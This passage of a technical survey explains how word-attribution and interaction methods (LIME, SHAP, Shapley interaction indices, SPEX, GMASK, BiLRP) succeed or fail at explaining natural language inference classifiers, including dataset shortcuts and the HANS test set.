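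Word scores also don't show the direction of the relation. "A dog is running" entails "An animal is running", but if the sentences are swapped, the label is neutral. A classifier that only checks whether "dog" and "animal" are related would predict entailment in both orders. On the first pair, it could have the same word scores as a classifier that gets both orders right.

Negation and quantifiers change what the other words contribute. With "some", replacing a word with a more general one preserves truth, so "Some parrots talk" entails "Some birds talk". With "no", the direction reverses, so "No fish talk" entails "No carp talk". With "most", neither direction is valid. A word like "no" therefore doesn't favour a particular label, and a single score for it averages over contexts in which it has opposite effects.

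MacCartney and Manning give an example in which a premise about every firm in a poll supports a hypothesis about every big company in the poll. Replacing "every" with "some" or "most" in both sentences leaves their words matching as well as before, but the hypothesis no longer follows.

Who did what to whom depends on word order and grammar. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", though the two sentences contain the same words. LIME and SHAP switch words on and off but never rearrange them, so their scores don't measure the effect of order.

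Many pairs are neutral because the premise leaves out something the hypothesis states. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis adds that she does it "to help provide for her family". A method can give "family" a high score, but it can't score the missing statement about her motives, because the premise has no token for it. Removing more words from the premise doesn't help either. An analyst would have to add a sentence stating her motive and see whether the label changes to entailment. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) had people connect related phrases across such pairs, then automatically labelled the unconnected phrases as having no counterpart.

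### Cues in the hypothesis

A classifier can get the label right without working out any of these relations. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* traces the hypothesis-only shortcut in SNLI to the habits of crowd workers who had to write many hypotheses quickly. To write an entailment, they often replaced a specific word such as "dog" or "guitar" with "animal" or "instrument". For a contradiction, "sleeping" was an easy choice because it conflicts with almost any activity. Neutral hypotheses often added a reason or purpose. They were also longer, with a median of nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample entailment contained both "animals" and "outdoors".

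In 2018, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 67% accuracy on SNLI, and more recent ones still get close to that. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) reports 61.6% for a small network called ELECTRA-Small, compared with 89.4% when it had both sentences. *Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) reports 64.8% for a linear model that only counts words. Hypothesis-only classifiers can also work on pairs written by a language model. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses was right on 88% of pairs written by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI itself.

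These figures show that the data contain a shortcut, but a classifier that sees both sentences may not use it. One 2018 network, DIIN, was right on 93.4% of the SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve and on 72.7% of the others. This gap suggests that DIIN relied on the shortcut, although the solvable pairs may also be easier in other ways. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tests this more directly by replacing the premises with uninformative ones. RoBERTa's accuracy still differed by 23.3 points between the two groups, so it was using the hypothesis when the premise was uninformative.

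In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited premises so that the correct label changed while the cue in the hypothesis stayed. Models given both sentences could follow the new premise even when a strong cue favored a different label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the same idea to more tasks and datasets and found that reliance on cues varies between them. Most real classifiers probably use both cues and comparison between the sentences.

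Word scores reveal the shortcut best when a classifier ignores the premise completely, because leave-one-out and SHAP then give every premise word a score of zero. A high score for "nobody" alongside near-zero scores for the premise words is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, and the suspicion is easy to test by swapping in a different premise.

Word scores are much harder to interpret when a word is both valid evidence and a shortcut. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* points out that "animal" is a more general word for "dog". It became a cue for entailment because crowd workers so often used it in valid inferences. High scores for "dog" and "animal" are therefore expected both from a classifier that uses the fact that dogs are animals and from one that treats each word as a separate clue for entailment. Replacing "dog" with "car" in the premise would distinguish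 the two classifiers, since only the second would still predict entailment.

Some cues, such as length, do not belong to any particular word. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that MNLI hypotheses more than one and a half times as long as their premise are disproportionately neutral. When they had a language model rewrite such pairs to remove the difference in length but keep the correct label, the predicted probability of neutral fell by about 11 points on average. Every word adds a little to the length, so a word-level method can only spread the effect over the whole sentence.

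### Word overlap and HANS

The best-studied shortcut between the two sentences is to predict entailment whenever the premise contains the words of the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set of 30,000 pairs called HANS to detect it. In half of the pairs the hypothesis follows, and in the other half it doesn't. The pairs target three versions of the shortcut:

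| Shortcut | The classifier assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

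A network can easily learn these rules because they usually work. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training data that the overlap rule labels correctly and 261 that it labels incorrectly. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could handle these pairs by learning another shortcut, about negation, and keep the overlap rule.

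"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested BERT and three older networks, all trained on MNLI. All four almost always answered correctly when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. BERT did somewhat better than the others, but its accuracy was 0% on pairs where the subject and object were swapped in the hypothesis.

Classifiers of BERT's size still have this weakness. Ravuru and Srivastava found that, after ordinary training on MNLI, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. Always answering "entailment" would score 50%. Larger models mostly avoid the weakness. On a sample of 300 HANS pairs, all of Delaunay's decision models with at least three billion parameters scored between 89% and 94%, while two models with under a billion scored 68% and 74%. The two smaller models answered most of the overlap and subsequence pairs correctly,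 but only 16% to 21% of the constituent pairs in which the hypothesis doesn't follow.

Filtering a dataset can also make its labels harder to guess from word overlap alone. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, reports that this kind of guessing had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100%) of 57% before filtering and 40% on the hard subset afterwards.

Ravuru and Srivastava's rewriting test confirmed that word overlap affects predictions. When the rewritten sentences no longer shared more than two words, the probability of entailment fell by 15 points on average. This is an upper limit on the effect of overlap, because each rewrite often removed several cues together and may have changed other things. The results also suggest that a model's shortcuts can't be reliably inferred from its training data. The strongest of their ten cues in MNLI was a premise with "always"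 or "every" paired with a hypothesis with "never" or "no", but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it.

Word scores are poor at exposing the overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues give the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", which follows from it. A classifier that relies on word overlap and one that works out who paid whom both need "judge", "paid" and "actor" in both sentences. Low scores for "was" and "by" would hint that the classifier ignores the passive, though a low SHAP score can also be an average of opposite effects. Running the classifier once more with "judge" and "actor" exchanged in the premise shows which kind it is. The hypothesis no longer follows, but a classifier that relies on overlap would still predict entailment.

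Word scores can do well on a deletion test and still lose the relation between two sentences. Tongloy and colleagues trained a network that averages the word vectors of each sentence and compares the two averages. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish the judge paying the actor from the actor paying the judge. It still reached 77.8% on e-SNLI, slightly above the 76.6% of a transformer (a network built on self-attention, like BERT) of similar size. Deleting its top-scored word changed its answer in 43% of pairs, about the same as the 44% for a new transformer they had designed to have exact word scores.

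These were small networks without BERT's general training, so the gap between them might be larger at greater scale. The result still shows that word scores can do well on a deletion test even when the model cannot represent who did what to whom. Agreement with human highlights was even less informative, because ranking the rarest content word of the hypothesis first, without any model, matched the annotators better than any model's scores did.

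### If scores only measure importance

A defender of word scores can reply that they do what they were designed to do. Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP to divide a model's output fairly among its inputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to approximate a model near one text. They didn't claim that either method describes the steps of a computation. In the example with the man and the dog, a score of 0.25 for every word is correct for both classifiers because the four words are equally important in each. The scores leave out how each classifier combines the words, but that doesn't make them wrong.

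Word scores can still help an analyst choose which words to test. In Delaunay's planted rules, SHAP ranked the code words at the top with 96% to 99% precision when the rule involved two or more of them, whether it required them together or accepted any one. An analyst who knows which two words matter can run the model with neither, each alone, and both. Those four outputs identified the type of rule correctly in at least 98% of cases. Testing every pair of words in a long text would take far more runs.

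This is a good defence of the methods, but if it is right, they can't be used for what people most want from them on sentence pairs. If the scores measure only importance, high scores for "smiling" and "frowning" are no evidence that the classifier found a conflict between them, because the adding classifier has the same scores and finds none. A list of the important words often comes close to the reason for the verdict on a film review, but the reason for a contradiction is the relation between the words, which the list omits.

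In the comparing classifier, "smiling" has no effect without "frowning", so its score of 0.4 means only that it received 40% of the credit under Shapley's rules. The score doesn't mean that the word was 40% of the reason for the prediction, or that it would count as evidence of contradiction next to a different hypothesis.

Low scores can support a stronger conclusion than high ones. If leave-one-out and SHAP both give "smiling" a score of zero, the classifier probably did not compare it with "frowning". If both words score highly, the classifier may have compared them, but the analyst cannot tell without checking the outputs when one of the words is removed.

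## Scoring pairs and groups of words

An explanation can include a separate score for what two words do together. To calculate it, an analyst runs the classifier with both words in the text, with only the first, with only the second and with neither. If v is the output, the interaction between the words is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

For "smiling" and "frowning" in the comparing classifier, this gives the 0.8 calculated earlier. In the adding classifier, it gives 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 = 0, so the interaction differs between two classifiers with the same SHAP scores. It also differs between the straight and crossed classifiers from the example with the man and the dog. "Man" and "person" have an interaction of 0.5 in the straight classifier and 0 in the crossed one, and these values are reversed for "man" and "animal".

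A positive interaction means two words have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A negative interaction means they partly duplicate each other, which *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) calls redundancy. If either "superb" or "magnificent" alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and both together also give 1, their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

The result also depends on which output the analyst uses. Suppose the log-odds of contradiction are −4 with neither of two words present, and each word adds 3. The log-odds are −1 with one word and 2 with both, so the interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.02, 0.27 and 0.88, which have an interaction of 0.36. The classifier only adds the two words' effects, but converting the log-odds to probabilities makes the words appear to interact. Logits or log-odds are therefore the safer choice for finding out whether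 a classifier compares two words.

### Longer texts and larger groups

These calculations leave the rest of the text in place, and their results can depend on it. A classifier might treat "smiling" and "frowning" as a conflict only if "children" and "kids" indicate that both sentences are about the same people. The interaction between "smiling" and "frowning" would then be large in the full text and zero without "kids".

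The Shapley interaction index averages over such contexts:

φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and the second bracket is the interaction when the only other words present are those in S. Each size of S, from 0 to n − 2 words, gets the same total weight.

Three or more words can also have a joint effect, and an explanation that stops at pairs has to put that effect somewhere. For example, suppose three words raise the output from 0 to 1 only when all three are present. Three well-known indices give these scores:

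| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single words, so it counts the same effect more than once. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a generalisation of Shapley values to sets of words, gives single words only their separate effects and divides the rest among the pairs. *Faith-Shap* (2022) uses the scores that best predict the model's output on all the shortened texts. With this method, each word gets a negative score, although adding a word never lowers the output.

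Shapley's four properties allow only one way to score single words but several ways to score pairs. Each pair index therefore needs a further condition to define it, and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) sets out these conditions side by side. No condition is obviously the right one, so two analysts using different indices can report different pair scores for the same model outputs.

The number of candidate groups is a bigger obstacle. Eleven words form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three, but a hundred words form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and more than 75 million groups of five. Methods that score every group up to a given size have usually been limited to about 20 inputs.

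A typical SNLI pair is short enough to avoid most of this computation. In the running example, measuring the interactions of all 28 premise-hypothesis word pairs with the other words in place takes 40 runs: one on the full text, eleven with one word missing and 28 with two missing. Averaging over all contexts takes 2,048 runs, and longer texts need a shortcut.

### Searching for the few interactions that matter

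*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few of the possible interactions are large. It writes the model's output as a sum with one term for each set of words. Each term adds a fixed amount if an even number of the set's words are present and subtracts it if an odd number are. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either on or off.

For "smiling" and "frowning" in the comparing classifier, the numbers are 0.3 for the empty set, −0.2 for "smiling", −0.3 for "frowning" and 0.2 for the pair. When both words are present, the single-word numbers change sign, and the sum 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0 matches the classifier's output. The interaction between the two words is four times the pair's number, or 0.8. In a longer text, four times a pair's number is its average interaction over all possible contexts.

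SPEX finds the large terms without trying every set:

1. Run the model on copies of the text with a carefully designed pattern of masked words. The design sorts the terms into bins (256 in the main experiments), and the outputs reveal only the sum of the terms in each bin. If few terms are large, many bins contain only one of them.
2. Repeat this with certain words switched from present to masked or the reverse. Each switch changes the sign of some terms, and the pattern of changes identifies the words in a bin's large term. The switches follow an error-correcting code, a technique for repairing garbled digital messages, so the method still works when small terms disturb a few of the signs.
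3. Sort the terms into bins in two other ways, and subtract every term found so far from all the bins that contain it. This can leave another bin with only one large term. Continue until no new terms appear.

With these settings, the design requires 16,128 copies for a text of eight to eleven words and 43,008 for one of about 1,000 to 2,000 words. The number of copies grows much more slowly than the text, which makes SPEX practical for long documents. SPEX makes no sense for the running example, which has only 2,048 possible copies. For texts of up to about 14 words, running the model on every possible copy takes less work than using SPEX.

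Kang and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicts the model's output on 10,000 new copies with random words masked. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time. For film reviews and a DistilBERT classifier, the results were:

| Words in the review | SPEX | Formula with all pairs | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
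| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | too costly | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | too costly | 0.59 | −17.31 |

SHAP's negative results are not as bad as they look, because its scores are designed to divide up the output for the full text, not to predict the output when half the words are masked. LIME is the fairer comparison, and its results show that a sum of word scores misses a good deal of what DistilBERT does even with a short review. Adding scores for pairs of words recovers most of the loss. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, adding all the pairs raised R² from 0.67 to 0.90, and SPEX's larger groups added only 0.03.

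Larger groups mattered more when a language model had to answer a question from several Wikipedia articles. With 8 to 15 sentences as the inputs, R² was 0.38 for LIME, 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with groups of up to three, and 0.87 for SPEX. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important group of three was the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. This agreement makes the explanation plausible. The R² figures are evidence about faithfulness, at least for masked texts.

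An accurate formula can still be hard to read. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX's formula had 370 terms on average, more than a third of all possible terms. The assumption that few interactions matter was therefore of little help for texts about as long as an SNLI pair. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand is slow and that SPEX can fail when many interactions are large.

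*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses another regularity to reduce the number of runs. When a large group of words has a large term, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. When one member was removed from the groups with the largest terms in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the resulting groups also had terms among the largest.

Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure because they split the data on one word, then split each part on a second word that matters there. ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked copies of the text and trains small trees to predict the outputs, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Together, the trees approximate the model using less compute, and a short calculation gives all their Fourier terms exactly. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

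ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of the runs that SPEX did for equally accurate explanations. SPEX takes roughly 20,000 runs for a text with 100 inputs, so this saves a lot of time with a slow model. With DistilBERT, which runs quickly, the whole procedure was only about three times as fast as SPEX. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's predictions were 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a sparse linear formula like LIME's, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew.

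The trees can miss an interaction between words that have no average effect individually. Suppose a classifier predicts contradiction whenever exactly one of two sentences contains "not". Over all four combinations, each "not" raises the output as often as it lowers it, so splitting on either one alone does not improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do badly when larger interactions contain no smaller ones. Negation in sentence pairs might well produce such cases.

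*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents a later method that corrects some of the trees' errors. The model's interactions equal the trees' interactions plus those in the difference between the model's and the trees' outputs. The method calculates the trees' interactions exactly and estimates the rest from the model's outputs on copies already run through the model.

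### Learning which words belong together

*Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021) presents GMASK, a method that sorts the words of both sentences in a pair into a few groups and learns which group the classifier's prediction depends on. GMASK does not calculate interactions.

It first uses a simpler method to select ten promising words. If six of them come from one sentence and four from the other, it creates four groups, one for each word in the smaller set. Every word starts with an equal chance of belonging to each group, and every group starts out equally important. The method then repeatedly draws an assignment of words to groups, picks one group, masks all the other words and runs the classifier. It adjusts the chances to meet three goals:

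- The classifier should give its original label when it has only the selected group.
- Each sentence's words should be spread evenly over the groups, so that every group mixes words from both sentences.
- One group, or a few, should have nearly all the importance.

To get a word's final score, the method multiplies the word's chance of belonging to each group by that group's importance, then adds the results. If "frowning" has a 0.8 chance of being in a group with importance 0.9 and a 0.2 chance of being in one with importance 0.1, its score is 0.74. The amount of computation grows with the number of words times the number of groups, instead of the number of words squared. The method learns by sending gradients back through the classifier, so it needs more access to the classifier than LIME does, although Chen and colleagues call it model-agnostic.

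They tested it on NLI and on three datasets that ask whether two texts mean the same thing. The most informative comparison is with masks that the same researchers learned for each word separately, since that isolates the effect of grouping. For BERT, the average drops in probability after removing the top one to ten words were:

| Method | e-SNLI | Quora | QQP | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.221 | 0.153 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
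| Separate word masks | 0.292 | 0.232 | 0.139 | 0.130 |
| Word-group masks | 0.319 | 0.309 | 0.181 | 0.200 |

Grouping helped on every dataset but least on e-SNLI, where another method that scores words separately reached 0.310. In a second test, which compared removing the most important words first with removing the least important first, grouping raised the e-SNLI result from 0.369 to 0.576. Given only the four top-scored words, BERT gave its original label about 80% of the time on every dataset except MRPC, which has much longer sentences. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT tends to rely on connections between words.

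The groups are weak evidence for that conclusion because the second goal forces every group to mix words from both sentences, whether or not the classifier combines them. In the adding classifier, "smiling" and "frowning" together give the highest output, so GMASK would probably put them in the same group even though their interaction is zero. The final explanation is again one number per word, and the removal tests measure only how well those numbers rank the words.

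In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man playing an electric guitar on stage, and the hypothesis describes a man playing banjo on the floor. For an older network, the separate masks ranked "guitar", "man", "banjo" and "a" highest, while the group masks gave high scores to "electric", "guitar" and "banjo". The second list looks better given the task, but that is little evidence about the network.

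### Models that encode the sentences separately

Search engines and other systems that compare many texts often encode each text separately. The model turns each sentence into a vector and measures their similarity with the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

similarity = e₁(a)e₁(b) + e₂(a)e₂(b) + … + eₕ(a)eₕ(b)

Here eₘ(a) is entry m of the vector for sentence a, and h is the number of entries. Each product has one factor from each sentence, which makes it possible to score pairs of words with a backward pass. BiLRP, a method that researchers first used on images, applies LRP to each entry separately. This gives every word a score for its part in that entry. The pair score for word i in one sentence and word j in the other is then

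Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ (score of i in eₘ(a)) × (score of j in eₘ(b))

In an invented example, the sentences "dog runs" and "puppy sleeps" are each represented by a vector with two entries. "Dog" and "puppy" each contribute 2 to their sentence's first entry, "runs" contributes 1 to the second, and "sleeps" contributes −1 to the second. The similarity is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. BiLRP gives "dog" and "puppy" a pair score of 4, "runs" and "sleeps" a score of −1, and the other two pairs 0.

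Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, combined BiLRP with the rules that hold attention weights and LayerNorm's denominator constant. To test it, they trained a version of BERT to predict how many nouns, including names, two sentences share. The correct explanation should link each shared noun to its match and nothing else. The average cosine similarity between the calculated and correct pair scores, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.81 for BiLRP. It was 0.67 for a simple comparison of the tokens' vectors, which also linked identical words that were not nouns, and 0.62 for Hessian × product, which multiplies the inputs by second derivatives and is the pairwise counterpart of gradient × input.

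This is good evidence that BiLRP can find pairs a model relies on, though matching identical nouns is about the simplest relation two words can have. The network also made some errors on new sentences, so the pairs treated as correct were not always exactly the ones it used. A second test, on ordinary similarity models, is less relevant here because Vasileiou and Eberle ranked individual words by the sum of their pair scores, so the test could not show whether the pairs were right.

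Across 1,379 sentence pairs explained with BiLRP, noun-noun and noun-verb matches had some of the highest total scores. Models not trained on similarity often relied on identical tokens, and one relied most on the match between the two separator tokens. Explaining one sentence pair took about two minutes, because vectors with 768 entries require 1,536 backward passes.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extend integrated gradients in the same way ("Siamese" means that both sentences go through the same encoder). They start from an expression with the same form as the interaction between two words, but with whole sentences in place of the words:

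f(a, b) − f(a, r) − f(r, b) + f(r, r)

Here r is a reference input made up of padding tokens. The method modifies the encoder to turn r into a vector of zeros, so the last three terms vanish and the pair scores add up exactly to the similarity. This modification requires retraining. The best modified model's correlation with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100, was 85.9, compared with 87.6 for the original. According to Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a later version of the method gives approximate scores for unmodified models.

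For that best model, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the token pairs to get reliably close to its output. The 5% of pairs with the largest scores added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because large positive and negative scores often cancel.

Accurate scores for the original words also required too much computation for this model. The sums had not converged after 2,500 steps for the early layers, but 50 steps were enough at layer nine. By layer nine, self-attention has mixed each token's vector with the others in its sentence, so a score for "not" there can also include the effect of "good".

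Neither method applies directly to a classifier that reads both sentences together. A model that encodes the sentences separately combines them only in the dot product, where each factor depends on one sentence. When a model encodes them jointly, self-attention mixes them from the first layer, so no later vector depends on the hypothesis alone, and the logit is not a sum of products with one factor from each sentence.

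Encoding the sentences separately doesn't solve the problem for NLI either. Many NLI models pass the two vectors to a further network instead of taking their dot product. A plain dot product also stays the same if the sentences are swapped, whereas entailment depends on which sentence is the premise. Opitz and colleagues describe an alternative that represents texts as boxes, so that one box inside another can stand for entailment.

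For a joint classifier, the nearest equivalent is Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice. It first calculates one word's score, then measures how much another word contributes to that score. This gives each pair a score, but it requires second derivatives of the whole network. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) also uses second derivatives, for language models, but combines the results into one score per token rather than a score for each pair.

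### What an interaction score leaves out

An interaction of 0.8 between "smiling" and "frowning" means that the classifier's response to one word depends on the other, which rules out the adding classifier. But the interaction doesn't show what relation the classifier found between the words, or whether it found one at all.

A positive interaction means that two words' effects reinforce each other, and a negative one means that they duplicate each other. The sign doesn't show whether the words are similar or opposite in meaning. The synonyms "children" and "kids" could have a positive interaction for contradiction, just as "smiling" and "frowning" do, because the contradiction needs both pairs.

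The interaction value is also the same whichever word comes first in the formula, so a high value for "dog" and "animal" doesn't show that the classifier distinguishes the more general word from the more specific one. Swapping the two sentences would test whether it does.

A classifier could even produce the 0.8 without comparing the sentences. It might have learned that texts with both "smiling" and "frowning" are usually contradictions, wherever the words occur. One could test this by moving both words into the premise, as in "Children smiling and frowning at a camera", and using a hypothesis that mentions no facial expression. Masking words can't test this because it doesn't move them from one sentence to the other.

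Kang and colleagues' study of GPT-4o mini shows how much interpretation a group of words may need from the reader. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley heads away from the five people, which leaves no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a group of four words that pushed it towards the wrong answer: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suspect that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem, which is a reasonable guess, but the four words alone don't establish it.

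### The baseline matters for pairs too

A leave-one-out score compares the real text with one altered version, while measuring an interaction in the full text requires three altered versions. If unfamiliar wording shifts each altered output by a random amount of about 0.1, a leave-one-out score is typically off by 0.1 and an interaction by about 0.17. Measuring interactions also still requires choosing whether to delete words, mask them or replace them in some other way.

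Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained small networks to distinguish correctly nested sequences of round and square brackets from sequences in which one bracket had been swapped for another. The networks made no errors, so they must have learned which opening bracket belongs to which closing one, and a faithful method should give those pairs the highest interaction scores.

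They then applied the methods to RoBERTa, trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Here they checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically, such as a subject with its verb. In both tests, a score of 1 means that the expected partner always ranked first, and random scores would get about 0.5:

| Method | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, other type | English, zeros | English, padding |
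|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both at once | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.746 | 0.668 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.577 | 0.516 |

The Shapley interaction index did little better than chance on the brackets when the baseline was vectors of zeros. It was perfect when the baseline swapped round and square brackets. That baseline works because it keeps the sequence correctly nested, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a sentence pair. The index scored 0.989 with a baseline drawn from real sequences that fit the remaining brackets, but such a baseline is much harder to construct for English.

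The simplest method in the table removes two items together and records the change, without subtracting their separate effects. It did about as well as the Shapley indices, so a high score in these tests doesn't prove that a method separates the joint effect of two words from their individual importance.

The ranking of baselines also changed between the tests. A baseline of zeros worked poorly for the brackets but gave some of the best results for RoBERTa. Jumelet and Zuidema limited the English sentences to 14 words so that they could calculate the Shapley indices exactly. They could not tell whether the English scores were lower because of the methods or because RoBERTa relied less on grammatical links than they had expected.

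## Results on natural language inference models

Jumelet and Zuidema knew which pairs a faithful method should find in the bracket experiment, but nobody knows the correct pairs for a network trained on SNLI. Most studies of NLI explanations therefore either compare the explanations with words that people highlighted or remove words and measure how the prediction changes. Both tests check single words better than they check links between the two sentences.

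### LIME on one sentence at a time

Thorne and colleagues explained an LSTM that labels about 81% of SNLI pairs correctly. They ran LIME twice on each pair, once deleting words only from the premise and once only from the hypothesis, and compared the selected words with the e-SNLI highlights. Their measure, F1, combines precision P (the share of selected words that people also highlighted) with recall R (the share of highlighted words that the method selected):

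F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Method | Premise F1 | Hypothesis F1 | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select every word | 31 | 52 | none |
| Attention above a threshold | 19.6 | 39.9 | 0.01 |
| Attention with extra training goals | 22.2 | 57.8 | not given |
| Anchor | 27.1 | 58.0 | 10 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Tagger trained on human highlights | 55.7 | 65.4 | 0.02 |

The first row follows from the precision of selecting everything, which is 18.5% for the premise and 35.2% for the hypothesis. Attention did worse than selecting everything on both sentences. LIME did much better on the premise and somewhat better on the hypothesis, but it took about a minute per pair on one processor thread.

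These figures measure plausibility, because the comparison is with words people chose, not with anything the LSTM computed. A high score can mean little. The tagger in the last row got the best scores even though it learned to mark words that people often highlight, such as "man", "woman" and "dog", instead of the words that mattered in the particular pair. The extra goals for attention have a similar problem. They train the network to give a high weight to at least one word in each sentence, except in the premise of a neutral pair. The e-SNLI instructions gave annotators the same rule for highlighting words.

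Running LIME on one sentence at a time has two advantages. A word that occurs in both sentences gets a separate score in each, and the classifier's input always includes one complete sentence. But this method can't measure the interaction between a premise word and a hypothesis word, because that requires the classifier's output with both words removed, and neither run removes both at once.

Suppose only "smiling" and "frowning" can be switched off. For the comparing classifier, the premise run gives "smiling" a score of 0.8 and the hypothesis run gives "frowning" 1.0. A second classifier starts at −0.8 and adds 0.8 for "smiling" and 1.0 for "frowning". It never compares the words, but its output differs from the comparing classifier's only when both are missing. Separate runs never switch off both words, so they give the two classifiers the same scores. For the same reason, they can't distinguish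 the straight classifier from the crossed one.

Kim, Jang and Allan (2020), in *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference*, added some information about the relation between the sentences by scoring each token for three tags. "Match" marks words whose meaning both sentences share, "conflict" marks words that can't be true together, and "mismatch" marks words without a counterpart. A separate network learns to predict how the classifier's output will change when words are removed, which makes each new explanation much faster than LIME's. The method's scores were also more precise than LIME's when compared with human annotations. They also report that gradient-based methods often underestimate the importance of "not", although deleting it can turn an entailment into a contradiction.

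In the running example, such tags could separate "children" and "kids" from "smiling" and "frowning", which a single list of scores cannot do. But if a sentence pair contained two conflicts, the reader would still have to guess which words conflict with each other.

### Larger models and human highlights

If more accurate classifiers have reasons closer to people's, a good explanation method should show this. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) looked for this trend in four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT, ranging from 22 million to 304 million parameters (learned numbers).

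They explained 100 e-SNLI predictions from each model with LIME and measured overlap, which is the number of words marked by both LIME and a person divided by the number marked by either. If LIME marks "waving" and "frowning" and a person marks "smiling" and "frowning", the overlap is one third.

| Model | Accuracy | Overlap with people | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 92.0% | 0.282 | 0.726 |
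| Small | 92.2% | 0.259 | 0.724 |
| Base | 93.1% | 0.254 | 0.764 |
| Large | 93.2% | 0.256 | 0.778 |

Accuracy rose but overlap did not, which is weak evidence for Heyen and colleagues' conclusion that LIME's explanations don't match what the models compute. The largest model is only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the smallest, so there was little reason to expect a visible change in the highlights. And if a model relies on shortcuts, a faithful explanation of it should differ from people's explanations.

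Comprehensiveness was highest for the largest model, which might mean that LIME explains it more faithfully, but the difference of 0.05 is only about twice the standard error of each figure. On MNLI, comprehensiveness rose from 0.785 to 0.823, with a dip for the base model.

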